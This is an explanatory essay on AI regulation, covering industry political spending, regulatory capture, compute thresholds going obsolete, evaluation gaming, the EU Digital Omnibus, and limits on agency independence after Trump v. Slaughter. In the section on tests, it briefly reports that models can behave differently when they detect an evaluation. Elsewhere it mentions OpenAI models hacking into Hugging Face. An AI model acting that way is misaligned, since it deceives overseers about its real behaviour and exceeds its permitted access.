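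According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future and its allies want to block state AI laws and punish the lawmakers who promote them. A rival network, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit doesn't spend the money on elections.

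The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. The networks then became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to closely contested races in the general election, and campaign-finance observers told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost.

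So money did not reliably win elections, but it may still have bought influence. A legislator who saw what the two networks spent on one primary may decide not to sponsor an AI bill. Spending records would not show that effect, and nobody has measured it.

### What would prove capture

The Southwest case was unusually clear. The law required the inspections, the airline had missed them, and people inside the agency said who had blocked enforcement and why. American oversight of AI rarely produces such evidence because most of it is voluntary, so when a company declines to share a model with CAISI, no official has failed to enforce a rule.

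The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that proving capture takes more than showing that a rule matches one group's wishes. An investigator also has to say what the public interest required, show that the policy departed from it, and show that officials would have decided differently without the industry's pressure.

The EU's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk AI shows how difficult it is to identify capture. Companies had called for the AI Act to be simplified, and Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission adopted their position uncritically. These reports are evidence of influence, but few member states were ready to apply the rules, so officials also had a reason to delay that was unrelated to lobbying. If companies request and get another postponement once the national authorities are ready, the case for capture will be much stronger.

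Some who allege capture have something to gain. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations seem to serve their own interests, including Andreessen Horowitz, which made its accusation to a House of Lords committee in 2023. Two years later the firm supplied half of Leading the Future's initial funding. Accusations of capture can also be used to remove regulation. Wei and colleagues cite research on Boston, where complaints that the taxi industry had captured its regulators helped justify deregulating ride-hailing. None of this makes an accusation false, but it's a good reason to ask for evidence.

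#### Are safety advocates capturing policy too?

Critics of AI regulation say that safety advocates and their funders have done the same things they accuse companies of doing. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by a co-founder of Facebook and now called Coefficient Giving, helped pay for fellows who advised congressional offices on AI. Like lobbyists, those fellows could set agendas and share an outlook. Researchers who study corporate influence also have funders. Birhane's laboratory, for example, lists the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative among its funders.

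A foundation's influence on policy isn't strictly regulatory capture, because the foundation isn't the regulated industry and doesn't save money when a rule changes. But a small group with unusual opinions could push policy away from the public interest, and the same test should apply to it. Someone would have to show that a particular rule harms the public and that officials would not have adopted it without the advocates' money.

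The charge is stronger against Anthropic, which sells AI and also supports regulating it. If Anthropic were acting as Stigler's theory predicts, it would back rules that burden small competitors most. But it endorsed California's 2025 safety law, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, the law largely requires things that Anthropic was already doing, which fits the former staffer's account of why big companies sometimes welcome rules. Anthropic might have endorsed the law out of either sincerity or self-interest.

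Some critics think that safety advocates have brought about too much regulation, but others think that talk of safety has led to too little by helping companies avoid it. Yew and Judge argued in 2025 that technical claims about AI safety can divert governments towards voluntary standards that suit the industry. Anyone who alleges capture has to say which rules would have served the public better, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about which group has captured the regulator.

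### Remedies and the evidence for them

Most proposals try to make the industry's influence visible or to strengthen the people who counter it. Campaign Legal Center wants stricter disclosure of political money and better enforcement of the rule that super PACs must stay independent of candidates. Above all, it wants to end the legal framework, set largely by the Supreme Court in 2010, that allows unlimited election spending. That would require the court to reverse its position or the country to amend its constitution. Disclosure is easier, but most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted it would be enough. One thought publishing lobbyists' meetings with officials would help only slightly.

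A revolving-door rule that barred officials from joining AI companies for several years would make them less beholden to future employers, but it would also discourage the few qualified people from working for the government at all. Higher public salaries would reduce the conflict of interest, though no government is likely to match what the companies pay. Many of the interviewees thought specific measures could do little about officials who simply share the industry's outlook.

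Wei and colleagues' interviewees were more hopeful about giving the public a formal say through notice and comment, but the research is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that agencies do respond to comments but that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A comment period open to everyone may therefore help the groups that can afford to write good comments.

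Based on Olson's argument, a different remedy would be to pay someone to represent the public. Many American states have an office that argues for households when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. Wei and colleagues suggest public advocates of this sort, but they call their discussion of remedies preliminary, and no government has tried this with AI.

Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against other industries. They recommend strict rules for contacts between officials and companies, as public-health experts do for tobacco, along with protest, lawsuits and investigative journalism. They admit that such efforts have often fallen short. The best evidence they cite is a review of climate activism, which found strong evidence that it shifts public opinion and media coverage, and moderate evidence that it affects voting and what politicians say. Those effects may not change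 how an agency applies its rules.

Wei and colleagues give most weight to independent expertise, which would let officials check what companies tell them. This might not lead to stricter rules, since the former staffer thought technical advisers sometimes make Congress less likely to adopt the most extreme regulation, although that could be because the advisers are right. But expertise is useful whichever way the industry is pushing, and it's cheap. The bill before Congress would give CAISSI $20 million a year, roughly what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

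## Obsolescence: when the rule stays the same and the technology moves on

In 1986 the US Congress required police to get a judge's warrant to read someone's emails if they were up to 180 days old, but not if they were older. Storage was expensive then and people downloaded their mail, so a message left on a company's computer for six months looked abandoned. Later, free webmail led people to keep everything, and the rule let police read years of private email without a warrant. A federal appeals court partly closed the gap in 2010. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to close it completely, but the Senate never passed the bill.

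If a rule will become obsolete as technology changes, people who dislike it can wait instead of repealing it or capturing its regulator.

### Why rules fall behind

Technology usually changes faster than law, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Amin, Zinaida and Ali (2026) write in *The Moral Check* that by the time anyone has formally identified a fault in AI, developers have moved on by several generations. The European Commission, for example, proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The Parliament and the member states' governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, seven years after the proposal.

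How much this delay matters depends on how quickly AI changes people's lives, which isn't the same as how quickly models improve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect models to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but each one still has to go through years of clinical trials.

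If they are right, legislators have more time than AI test scores suggest. A hospital that takes five years to reorganise around AI gives its regulator five years to learn. But some harms don't depend on organisations changing how they work, as when OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. Kapoor and colleagues also think existing rules are inadequate, and want "serious reforms" of institutions, including faster ways to test drugs.

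Even a parliament that could pass laws overnight would face Collingridge's dilemma: a technology is easy to control before anyone understands its harms, and hard to control afterwards. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Some doctors objected, but nobody could show what small doses did to the public. By the 1970s researchers had much better evidence, but refineries and car engines had come to depend on lead, and the United States did not finish banning it from road fuel until 1996. Waiting could have even worse consequences with AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because anyone can copy it.

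Procedure can also delay a regulator or stop it from acting even when the facts are clear, a problem lawyers call ossification. Notice and comment, and the lawsuits that can follow, take so much work that American officials may spend years preparing a change or leave an old rule alone. The GAO found that the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, took more than seven years on average to develop and issue the standards it completed between 1981 and 2010. In 1989 OSHA tried to update its exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once. A court threw out all the new limits in 1992 because the agency had not justified each one separately, and many limits from around 1970 stayed in force.

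OSHA may be an extreme case. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied four decades of federal rulemaking, mainly at the Interior Department, and in 2012 reported only weak and mixed evidence that ossification was a serious or widespread problem.

### A threshold set in computing power

Under the AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that such thresholds are appealing because training compute is quantifiable and officials can act on it early. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less of it.

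The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of using AI to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found the price fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

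These are all prices for running a finished model, but the EU's threshold counts the operations used to train one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Suppose a model with some worrying ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, ten times the EU's threshold. Suppose also that the required compute keeps falling at a steady rate, that developers use the savings to train equally able models more cheaply, and that nobody changes the threshold. If the compute falls by a factor of g each year, a new model with the same ability will slip under the threshold after log 10 / log g years. A model that takes 10^27 operations today will need twice as long:

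| Yearly fall in training compute | Model that needs 10^26 today | Model that needs 10^27 today |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years |
| Fiftyfold | 7 months | 14 months |

At the middle rate, the law would stop covering the first model in a year, although the model would be just as dangerous.

The rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI notes that published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, because researchers have few data points and companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. One study of algorithms alone works out at 2.2-fold, which would give the first model nearly three years above the threshold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would give it less than seven months. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works.)

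The fall may also slow, because some improvements save more compute on large training runs than on small ones, so the savings could shrink as runs get smaller.

The EU could keep the model covered by lowering the threshold, but it would then have to watch far more people. Reaching 10^25 operations in 100 days takes about 2,900 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what one Nvidia H100 achieves in training. If the computation needed fell tenfold each year, 29 chips could train the same model in the same time two years later. Inspectors who can find a building with 2,900 chips would struggle to find every room with 29. Barnett expects this kind of regulation to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train such a model.

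Barnett proposes slowing the technology so that the rule doesn't become obsolete. Governments would restrict research that makes training more efficient, perhaps by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. This is a drastic way to preserve a numerical limit, and Barnett concedes that it would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Developers can also get around a training threshold without any new discovery, by training a small model on the outputs of a large one or letting a model work for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one go may take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The EU's threshold does not count computing power used after training. That omission will matter more if the 13-fold trend continues,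 because the same money will buy about thirteen times as much work of a given quality next year. However, Roodman and Bye find that the fall in price slows with time, from 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

#### Too many models as well as too few

The same threshold can also cover too many models, because companies keep spending more on training. In one count, Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The 36 people in the EU unit that enforces these duties would then each have several models to oversee, many of them far less capable than the best.

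*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. A higher threshold would reduce the workload for a regulator with few staff, but it would let through more small, efficient models that are still capable. An official more worried about those models would lower the threshold instead.

The Act partly protects against this. Officials can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless. But a developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone, so officials have to find the model themselves. *Beyond Training* reasonably concludes that thresholds are still useful for initial screening but can't govern what happens after training.

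Legislators could make the threshold fall automatically, as many countries raise tax brackets with inflation. The Act contains no such formula, and the uncertainty about efficiency makes one risky. If the threshold fell tenfold a year while the compute required for a given capability fell only twofold, the threshold would be 125 times too low after three years. If the compute required fell fiftyfold a year, the threshold would be 125 times too high.

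A legislature could also replace the number with a general standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care. A duty to drive carefully still applies when cars improve, even if the speed limit may need changing. Some critics would go further and leave AI to general law. But somebody has to decide what "reasonable" means, and a later official can decide differently. A broad standard therefore makes obsolescence less likely and mandate change more likely.

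### Tests that developers learn to pass

Rules that require a model to pass a test can go out of date even faster, because the test changes how developers build the model. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended.

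A test can lose its value even if AI developers don't cheat. If a company trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best safety score, it may be choosing the version that is best at the test rather than the safest one. Test questions also leak into training data, as OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4. And tests quickly become too easy as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI.

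A model can also behave differently when it detects a test, so a test result may not show how it behaves otherwise. This weakens any rule that allows a release based on test results. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve the problem.

A model's weights normally stay fixed during an evaluation, so Gasser and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that models learn from a test while taking it. Models adapt between tests, when developers train the next version. Regulators therefore have some time to change the questions, if they can write new ones as fast as companies train new models.

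The main proposal is an expiry date for every major evaluation, so that a test stops counting unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. Signs that a test is failing would include scores bunching near the top, or results improving while performance in ordinary use does not. This is sensible, but legislators would need to decide what happens if a test expires before anyone has agreed on a replacement. If the duty to pass a test lapses with it, companies benefit from delay. If a company can't release anything until a new test exists, officials will face great pressure to approve a poor one.

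Checking products in ordinary use also helps. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU has since added road tests to its approval process. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report which found that monitoring AI after release lags well behind testing it beforehand.

#### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-based medical software seek advance authorisation for changes they expect to make after a product is approved. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes, how it will test them, and how it will judge the results. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Submitting a plan is optional, although Gasser and colleagues describe it as a requirement.

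For example, a company that sells software for spotting strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. It could promise to release the new version only if it still found 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. If the company later wanted the software to look for tumours too, it would have to go back to the FDA.

The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, according to Rost. About three-quarters were for radiology, and none used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. So this record covers narrow products whose makers can predict what will change. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't predict what its next version will be able to do. A plan for such a model would have to set out warning signs, such as a given level of hacking skill, and commit the developer to stop and report if they appeared.

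Change plans also don't update the law. They keep an approved product within the existing rules as it changes, but do nothing about a new kind of product that those rules don't cover.

### The Digital Omnibus: adaptation or retreat

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* calls the Act's first major revision, came into force on 27 July 2026. Companies were due to start meeting the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, six days later. The Omnibus postponed that deadline to December 2027, and the one for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028. It also eased some duties for smaller organisations and introduced a ban, from December 2026, on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

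The European Parliament presents this as adaptation, a simplification that keeps the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach. Much of the evidence supports that. Few national authorities were ready, and the technical standards for compliance were late. The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained its power to impose fines in August as planned. By Kapoor and colleagues' reasoning, the postponed rules were the safer ones to delay, because employers and banks change slowly while general-purpose models' abilities change fast.

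The ban also shows that European law can sometimes keep up with technology. In January 2026, users of the social network X caused an outcry by getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The ban took effect eleven months later.

Others read the Omnibus as a retreat. More than 120 civil-society groups condemned the wider package in November 2025 as a historic rollback of digital rights, and companies had lobbied for simpler rules. The sixteen-month delay also means that more high-risk systems may never have to comply, because those already on sale when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a given level of performance will cost about a thirtieth as much by the end of the delay, and employers will probably buy many more of these systems before the rules apply.

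Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus for almost the opposite reason. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they left those demands in place and only gave the EU more time. The same amendment can hardly be both cosmetic and a dismantling of the law. For now, most of it is better described as adaptation, though the exemption for older systems is a real loss.

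How governments use the extra time will be better evidence. By the summer of 2027 it should be clear how many of the 27 member states have authorities with staff and money, and whether companies have final technical standards to follow. If most countries are still as unprepared as they were in March 2026, the delay will have done little for oversight, whatever its motive. Removing hiring and credit from the list of high-risk uses would be a retreat even if the EU kept to the December 2027 date.

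Companies may also adapt their products to stay off the high-risk list. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that they will split up or relabel systems to do this. The paper offers no measurements, but national authorities could look for the practice once the rules apply, for instance by checking whether software sold as a "recruitment assistant" actually decides who gets an interview.

### What is easy to update is easy to weaken

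The European Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, which doesn't need a new law, though the Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends this kind of power because regulators need to revise thresholds quickly. The Commission could use it to lower the threshold to 10^24 if it was worried about efficient small models. It could also raise the threshold to 10^26 to please the industry, which would release every model between the old threshold and the new one from the automatic presumption of risk, and defend the increase as a sensible response to the growing number of models.

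Detailed rules that are hard to change have the opposite weakness. A later government can't easily relax them, but if the technology changes, those who want less oversight can instead block every update and let the rules become outdated, as the Senate did with email.

Legislators can reduce this conflict by making some changes easier than others. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list by a vote that binds every member, but adding a chemical takes an amendment that countries have to ratify. The AI Act has a somewhat similar arrangement for its list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add a use that is as risky as those already listed, but it can remove one only if the use no longer poses significant risks and the removal does not reduce overall protection. Those conditions are vague,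 but a court can check whether the Commission has met them.

Under a change plan, the manufacturer can alter the software but not the standard it must meet. A law on AI could similarly fix its purpose and a minimum level of protection, and let officials replace the tests and thresholds used to measure that protection.

Rules that tighten easily and loosen slowly have a drawback, since regulators can be too strict as well as too lenient. If officials set a threshold too low, they may spend years inspecting harmless models while small developers give up. Hanson has a similar fear, that regulators will only ever widen their scope. Such a rule also can't stop the legislature that wrote it from changing it. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law eight months later.

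## Entrenchment: how far a government can bind its successors

A promise that is best for a government to make today may be best to break later, which is known as the commitment problem. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained it in 1977 with the example of a government that wants to keep people off a flood plain. The government can announce that it will never build flood defences there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere and the government saves its money. But if they build on the plain anyway, the government will find it better to protect the houses than to let them flood. People can foresee this, so they build on the plain.

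A safety rule for AI has the same weakness. Suppose a government promises to block any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company then spends $5 billion on a model that narrowly fails the test, while a foreign competitor prepares to release a similar one. Blocking the model would mean losing jobs, tax revenue and perhaps a military lead, so officials will be tempted to make an exception. A company that expects the exception has less reason to make its model safe.

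Governments often want to change the rules after companies have invested. One answer is to give the decision to someone less tempted to do so. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the free-market think tank AEI, presents this as the economic case for independent regulators.

Elections add a second problem, because the next government may never have supported the promise. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that politicians who expect to lose power design agencies that their successors will find hard to control. They write detailed statutes, give an agency's leaders fixed terms, or place the agency outside the departments the president runs. This is entrenchment, which means making a rule or body harder for later governments to undo than an ordinary decision.

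Moe also explained why such agencies often work badly. A law usually needs votes from people who dislike it, so they get a say in the agency's design. Study notes on Moe's essay, adambrown.info's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, quote Moe as writing that opponents "want structures that allow politicians to get at the agency", along with procedures for appeal and delay. When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, for example, it required the commission to invite outsiders, including manufacturers, to draft safety standards before writing its own. Congress dropped the requirement in 1981. Entrenching an AI law would protect the concessions its opponents had won as firmly as the provisions its supporters wanted.

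### What insulation did for American agencies

Entrenchment does seem to help agencies last. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, compared American agencies that Congress had insulated from the president with agencies that it had not. Lewis used nearly the same data as in the 2002 study of how often agencies end, this time to estimate how several kinds of insulation affected an agency's chance of lasting fifty years:

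| Kind of insulation | Estimated chance of lasting fifty years |
|---|---|
| Exemption from the White House's normal budget review | About 60%, compared with 20% without it |
| Creation by statute | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than for agencies created by executive action |
| A limit on how many leaders may come from one party | More than twice as high as without it |
| Fixed terms for leaders | About 35%, compared with 25% without them |

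The figures control for the kind of work an agency did and for whether one party held both Congress and the presidency when the agency was created. Some figures rest on few cases, since only 23 agencies had a party limit. The effect of fixed terms is the smallest and the least certain.

Lewis estimates that an agency run by a commission typically lasts half as long as a similar agency with a single head. If the commissioners have fixed terms and only a limited number can belong to one party, the estimate rises to about two and a half times as long as the agency with a single head.

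Lewis argues that Congress leaves insulated agencies alone because it likes what they do. A president can't pull them far from what Congress wants, and the typical member of Congress changes views more slowly than the White House changes hands. Lewis assumes this part, because nobody has a measure of policy that works across hundreds of agencies. But the explanation fits the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed because Congress was hostile to it, even though it was exempt from the White House's budget review.

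These figures measure how long agencies last. They are weak evidence of how well agencies resist pressure, because an agency could survive for fifty years by doing whatever each president asked.

### The Supreme Court and removal protection

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, had most of the features that Lewis associates with a long life. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The 1914 law that created the commission also gave them removal protection, allowing a president to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

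In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and had a strong precedent. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a commissioner, William Humphrey, for similar reasons, and in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Roosevelt had no right to do so. It reasoned that the commission did not exercise the president's executive power, because its work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

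On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can use it only through other officials. Since a president can't answer to voters for officials he can't dismiss, Roberts reasoned, he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises that power. He cited the debates of the first Congress in 1789, when James Madison argued that legislators could not restrict the president's power to remove officials. Roberts concluded that the commission's work is executive because it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies on the government's behalf.

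Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises their argument that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing such officials, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress has set up independent agencies since 1887. The dissenters also complained that the majority had left open which other officials a president may now dismiss.

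The ruling ended the commissioners' protection but left the commission its powers. In earlier cases, the court also struck down removal protection and left the rest of the law in place. Presidents therefore gain control of powers that Congress might never have granted if it had expected this. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority but wants those legislative and judicial powers returned to Congress and the courts. That would be difficult because a president would probably veto a bill that took those powers away.

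The decision directly concerns one agency, but its reasoning applies to many others. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) lists agencies that the dissenters consider exposed, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Trump has also dismissed Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was broad enough to raise doubts about the job protections of ordinary civil servants, though other precedents still support those protections.

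#### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court treated the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, differently. Its governors serve for fourteen years, and a president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denies. The court voted five to four to let her stay while her lawsuit continues. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in the majority in both cases.

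The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains the case's two main holdings. First, Trump had to tell Cook the charges and give her a chance to answer before removing her, and he had not done so. Second, the governors' removal protection is constitutional because the Federal Reserve resembles the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses placed largely outside the president's control. The lower courts must still decide whether the allegation would justify removing Cook.

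Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck down this protection too, if the court had to consider it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. An interest-rate decision affects the public at least as much as an order against a misleading advertisement, so the exception depends heavily on history.

### What an American AI regulator could still have

The founding generation had nothing like an AI regulator. If Congress created one that could write rules, fine companies or sue them, the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders for any reason or none.

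An independent body could still investigate. Roberts cited an earlier ruling that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may just help Congress legislate, and wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it. Such a body could study AI models and publish what it found, and a president could not fire its director for embarrassing the White House. So it could perform two parts of oversight, learning what a project does and judging it, but the power to correct or stop the project would remain with people the president controls. Nobody has tested in court how far such a body could go to force a company to hand over an unreleased model.

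Congress has other ways to restrain a regulator's leaders. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) before an agency acts, or a supermajority vote, so that the president's party would need at least one vote from the other party. The Senate could also refuse to confirm nominees.

Such rules are better at preventing abuse than neglect. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to act, and no party may hold more than three seats. A president would need an opposition member's vote to use the commission against a political enemy, but could stop it from acting at all by dismissing the two opposition members and leaving their seats empty. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed one member, and could not decide cases for most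 of the year.

AEI argues that the dispute over dismissals is too narrow, because protection from removal is only one part of an agency's independence. Detailed legal duties and appeals to a court also protect an agency from political pressure. Lewis's figures partly support this, since fixed terms did less to help an agency survive than a statute or control over its budget request. But officials who know they can be dismissed at any time may give in to pressure even if the statute stays the same.

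The Federal Trade Commission has still acted against AI companies without its protection. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer-protection law, according to CBS News, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. But an agency that follows the president's priorities can be energetic when those priorities include scrutiny of the industry. A better test of its independence would be whether it continued an investigation that the president wanted dropped.

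### Laws for an unfriendly administration

Some designs are meant to work even if the president can dismiss the regulator. Asterisk borrows the engineering term "graceful degradation", which describes a system that keeps working when parts of it fail, as an aircraft can land after losing an engine. Applied to AI law, this means putting duties in statute and giving several institutions the means to act on them, so that a hostile president could slow oversight but not end it.

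Its best example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. Today, an engineer who sees a model do something dangerous before its release may have no protected way to report it, because most whistleblower laws cover only breaches of the law and few laws apply to AI. The bill would also protect reports of serious dangers to public safety, if the worker "reasonably believes" the danger exists.

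An engineer whose employer retaliated would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department issued no final decision within 180 days, the engineer could take the case to federal court. An unfriendly department could therefore delay a case for six months, but not indefinitely. Asterisk admits that officials could hastily reject the complaint before the deadline, but they would then have to issue a public decision. The bill would do more to help outsiders learn about a danger than to stop it, since winning a retaliation case doesn't take a model off the market.

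Asterisk also proposes giving Congress its own technical experts, either by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment or by creating a new body. This has looked more attractive since *Slaughter*, because a body that advises Congress is one of the few kinds that can still be independent of the president. It would need members of both parties to defend its budget, and senators from both, Democrat Ben Ray Luján and Republican Thom Tillis, introduced a bill to revive the office.

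A more ambitious proposal would pay for a network to give technical help to state attorneys general, who enforce many of the laws that apply to AI but mostly lack staff who can examine it. Asterisk would base this network at the Federal Trade Commission and protect it by statute. The commission has technologists and already works with the states, but a president who disliked a state's lawsuit could now dismiss commissioners until the help stopped. A service meant to survive a hostile president would be safer at a university or in an office of Congress.

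#### Washington's attempts to override the states

States are a useful backstop because a president can't dismiss their officials or repeal their laws. But Congress can override state law, and AI companies and the White House have asked it to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would sue states over their AI laws, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. Neither step cancels a state law, though a court might strike one down.

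Congress has since considered narrower versions. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override certain state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

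The draft House bill may leave many consumer laws in place. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the bill's target as state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Under that wording, a state could probably still regulate how employers use AI to choose staff, but might be unable to enforce safety rules for the companies that train the models.

A Senate draft would reportedly offer more in return for overriding state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to put AI companies under a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. When that report appeared in mid-September, Congress had still not passed a general override.

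The power to block a release would be much stronger than anything American officials have now, and no single state could use it as effectively. But the officials who held it would probably answer to a president who could dismiss them. If the president told them not to use it, the states could no longer act in their place. A law that set federal requirements and let states go further would avoid this problem, but companies would have to follow several sets of rules. The House draft's three-year limit is a partial safeguard, because the states would regain their authority unless Congress voted to extend the override.

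### Treaties and their exits

A treaty gives other countries a reason to object when a new government changes course. If the United States and China each limited AI development because the other did, an American president who abandoned the limits would have to expect China to do the same. Abandoning a purely domestic law has no such consequence. A treaty's limits can also outlast the government that supported them if they are written into domestic statutes. In 1998, Congress carried out an international convention by making it a crime for private citizens to possess chemical weapons, and that statute would remain if a president left the convention.

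Withdrawal clauses limit this protection, but few countries would join a treaty without one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and an explanation of the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The notice period gave other governments some warning but did not let them block the withdrawal.

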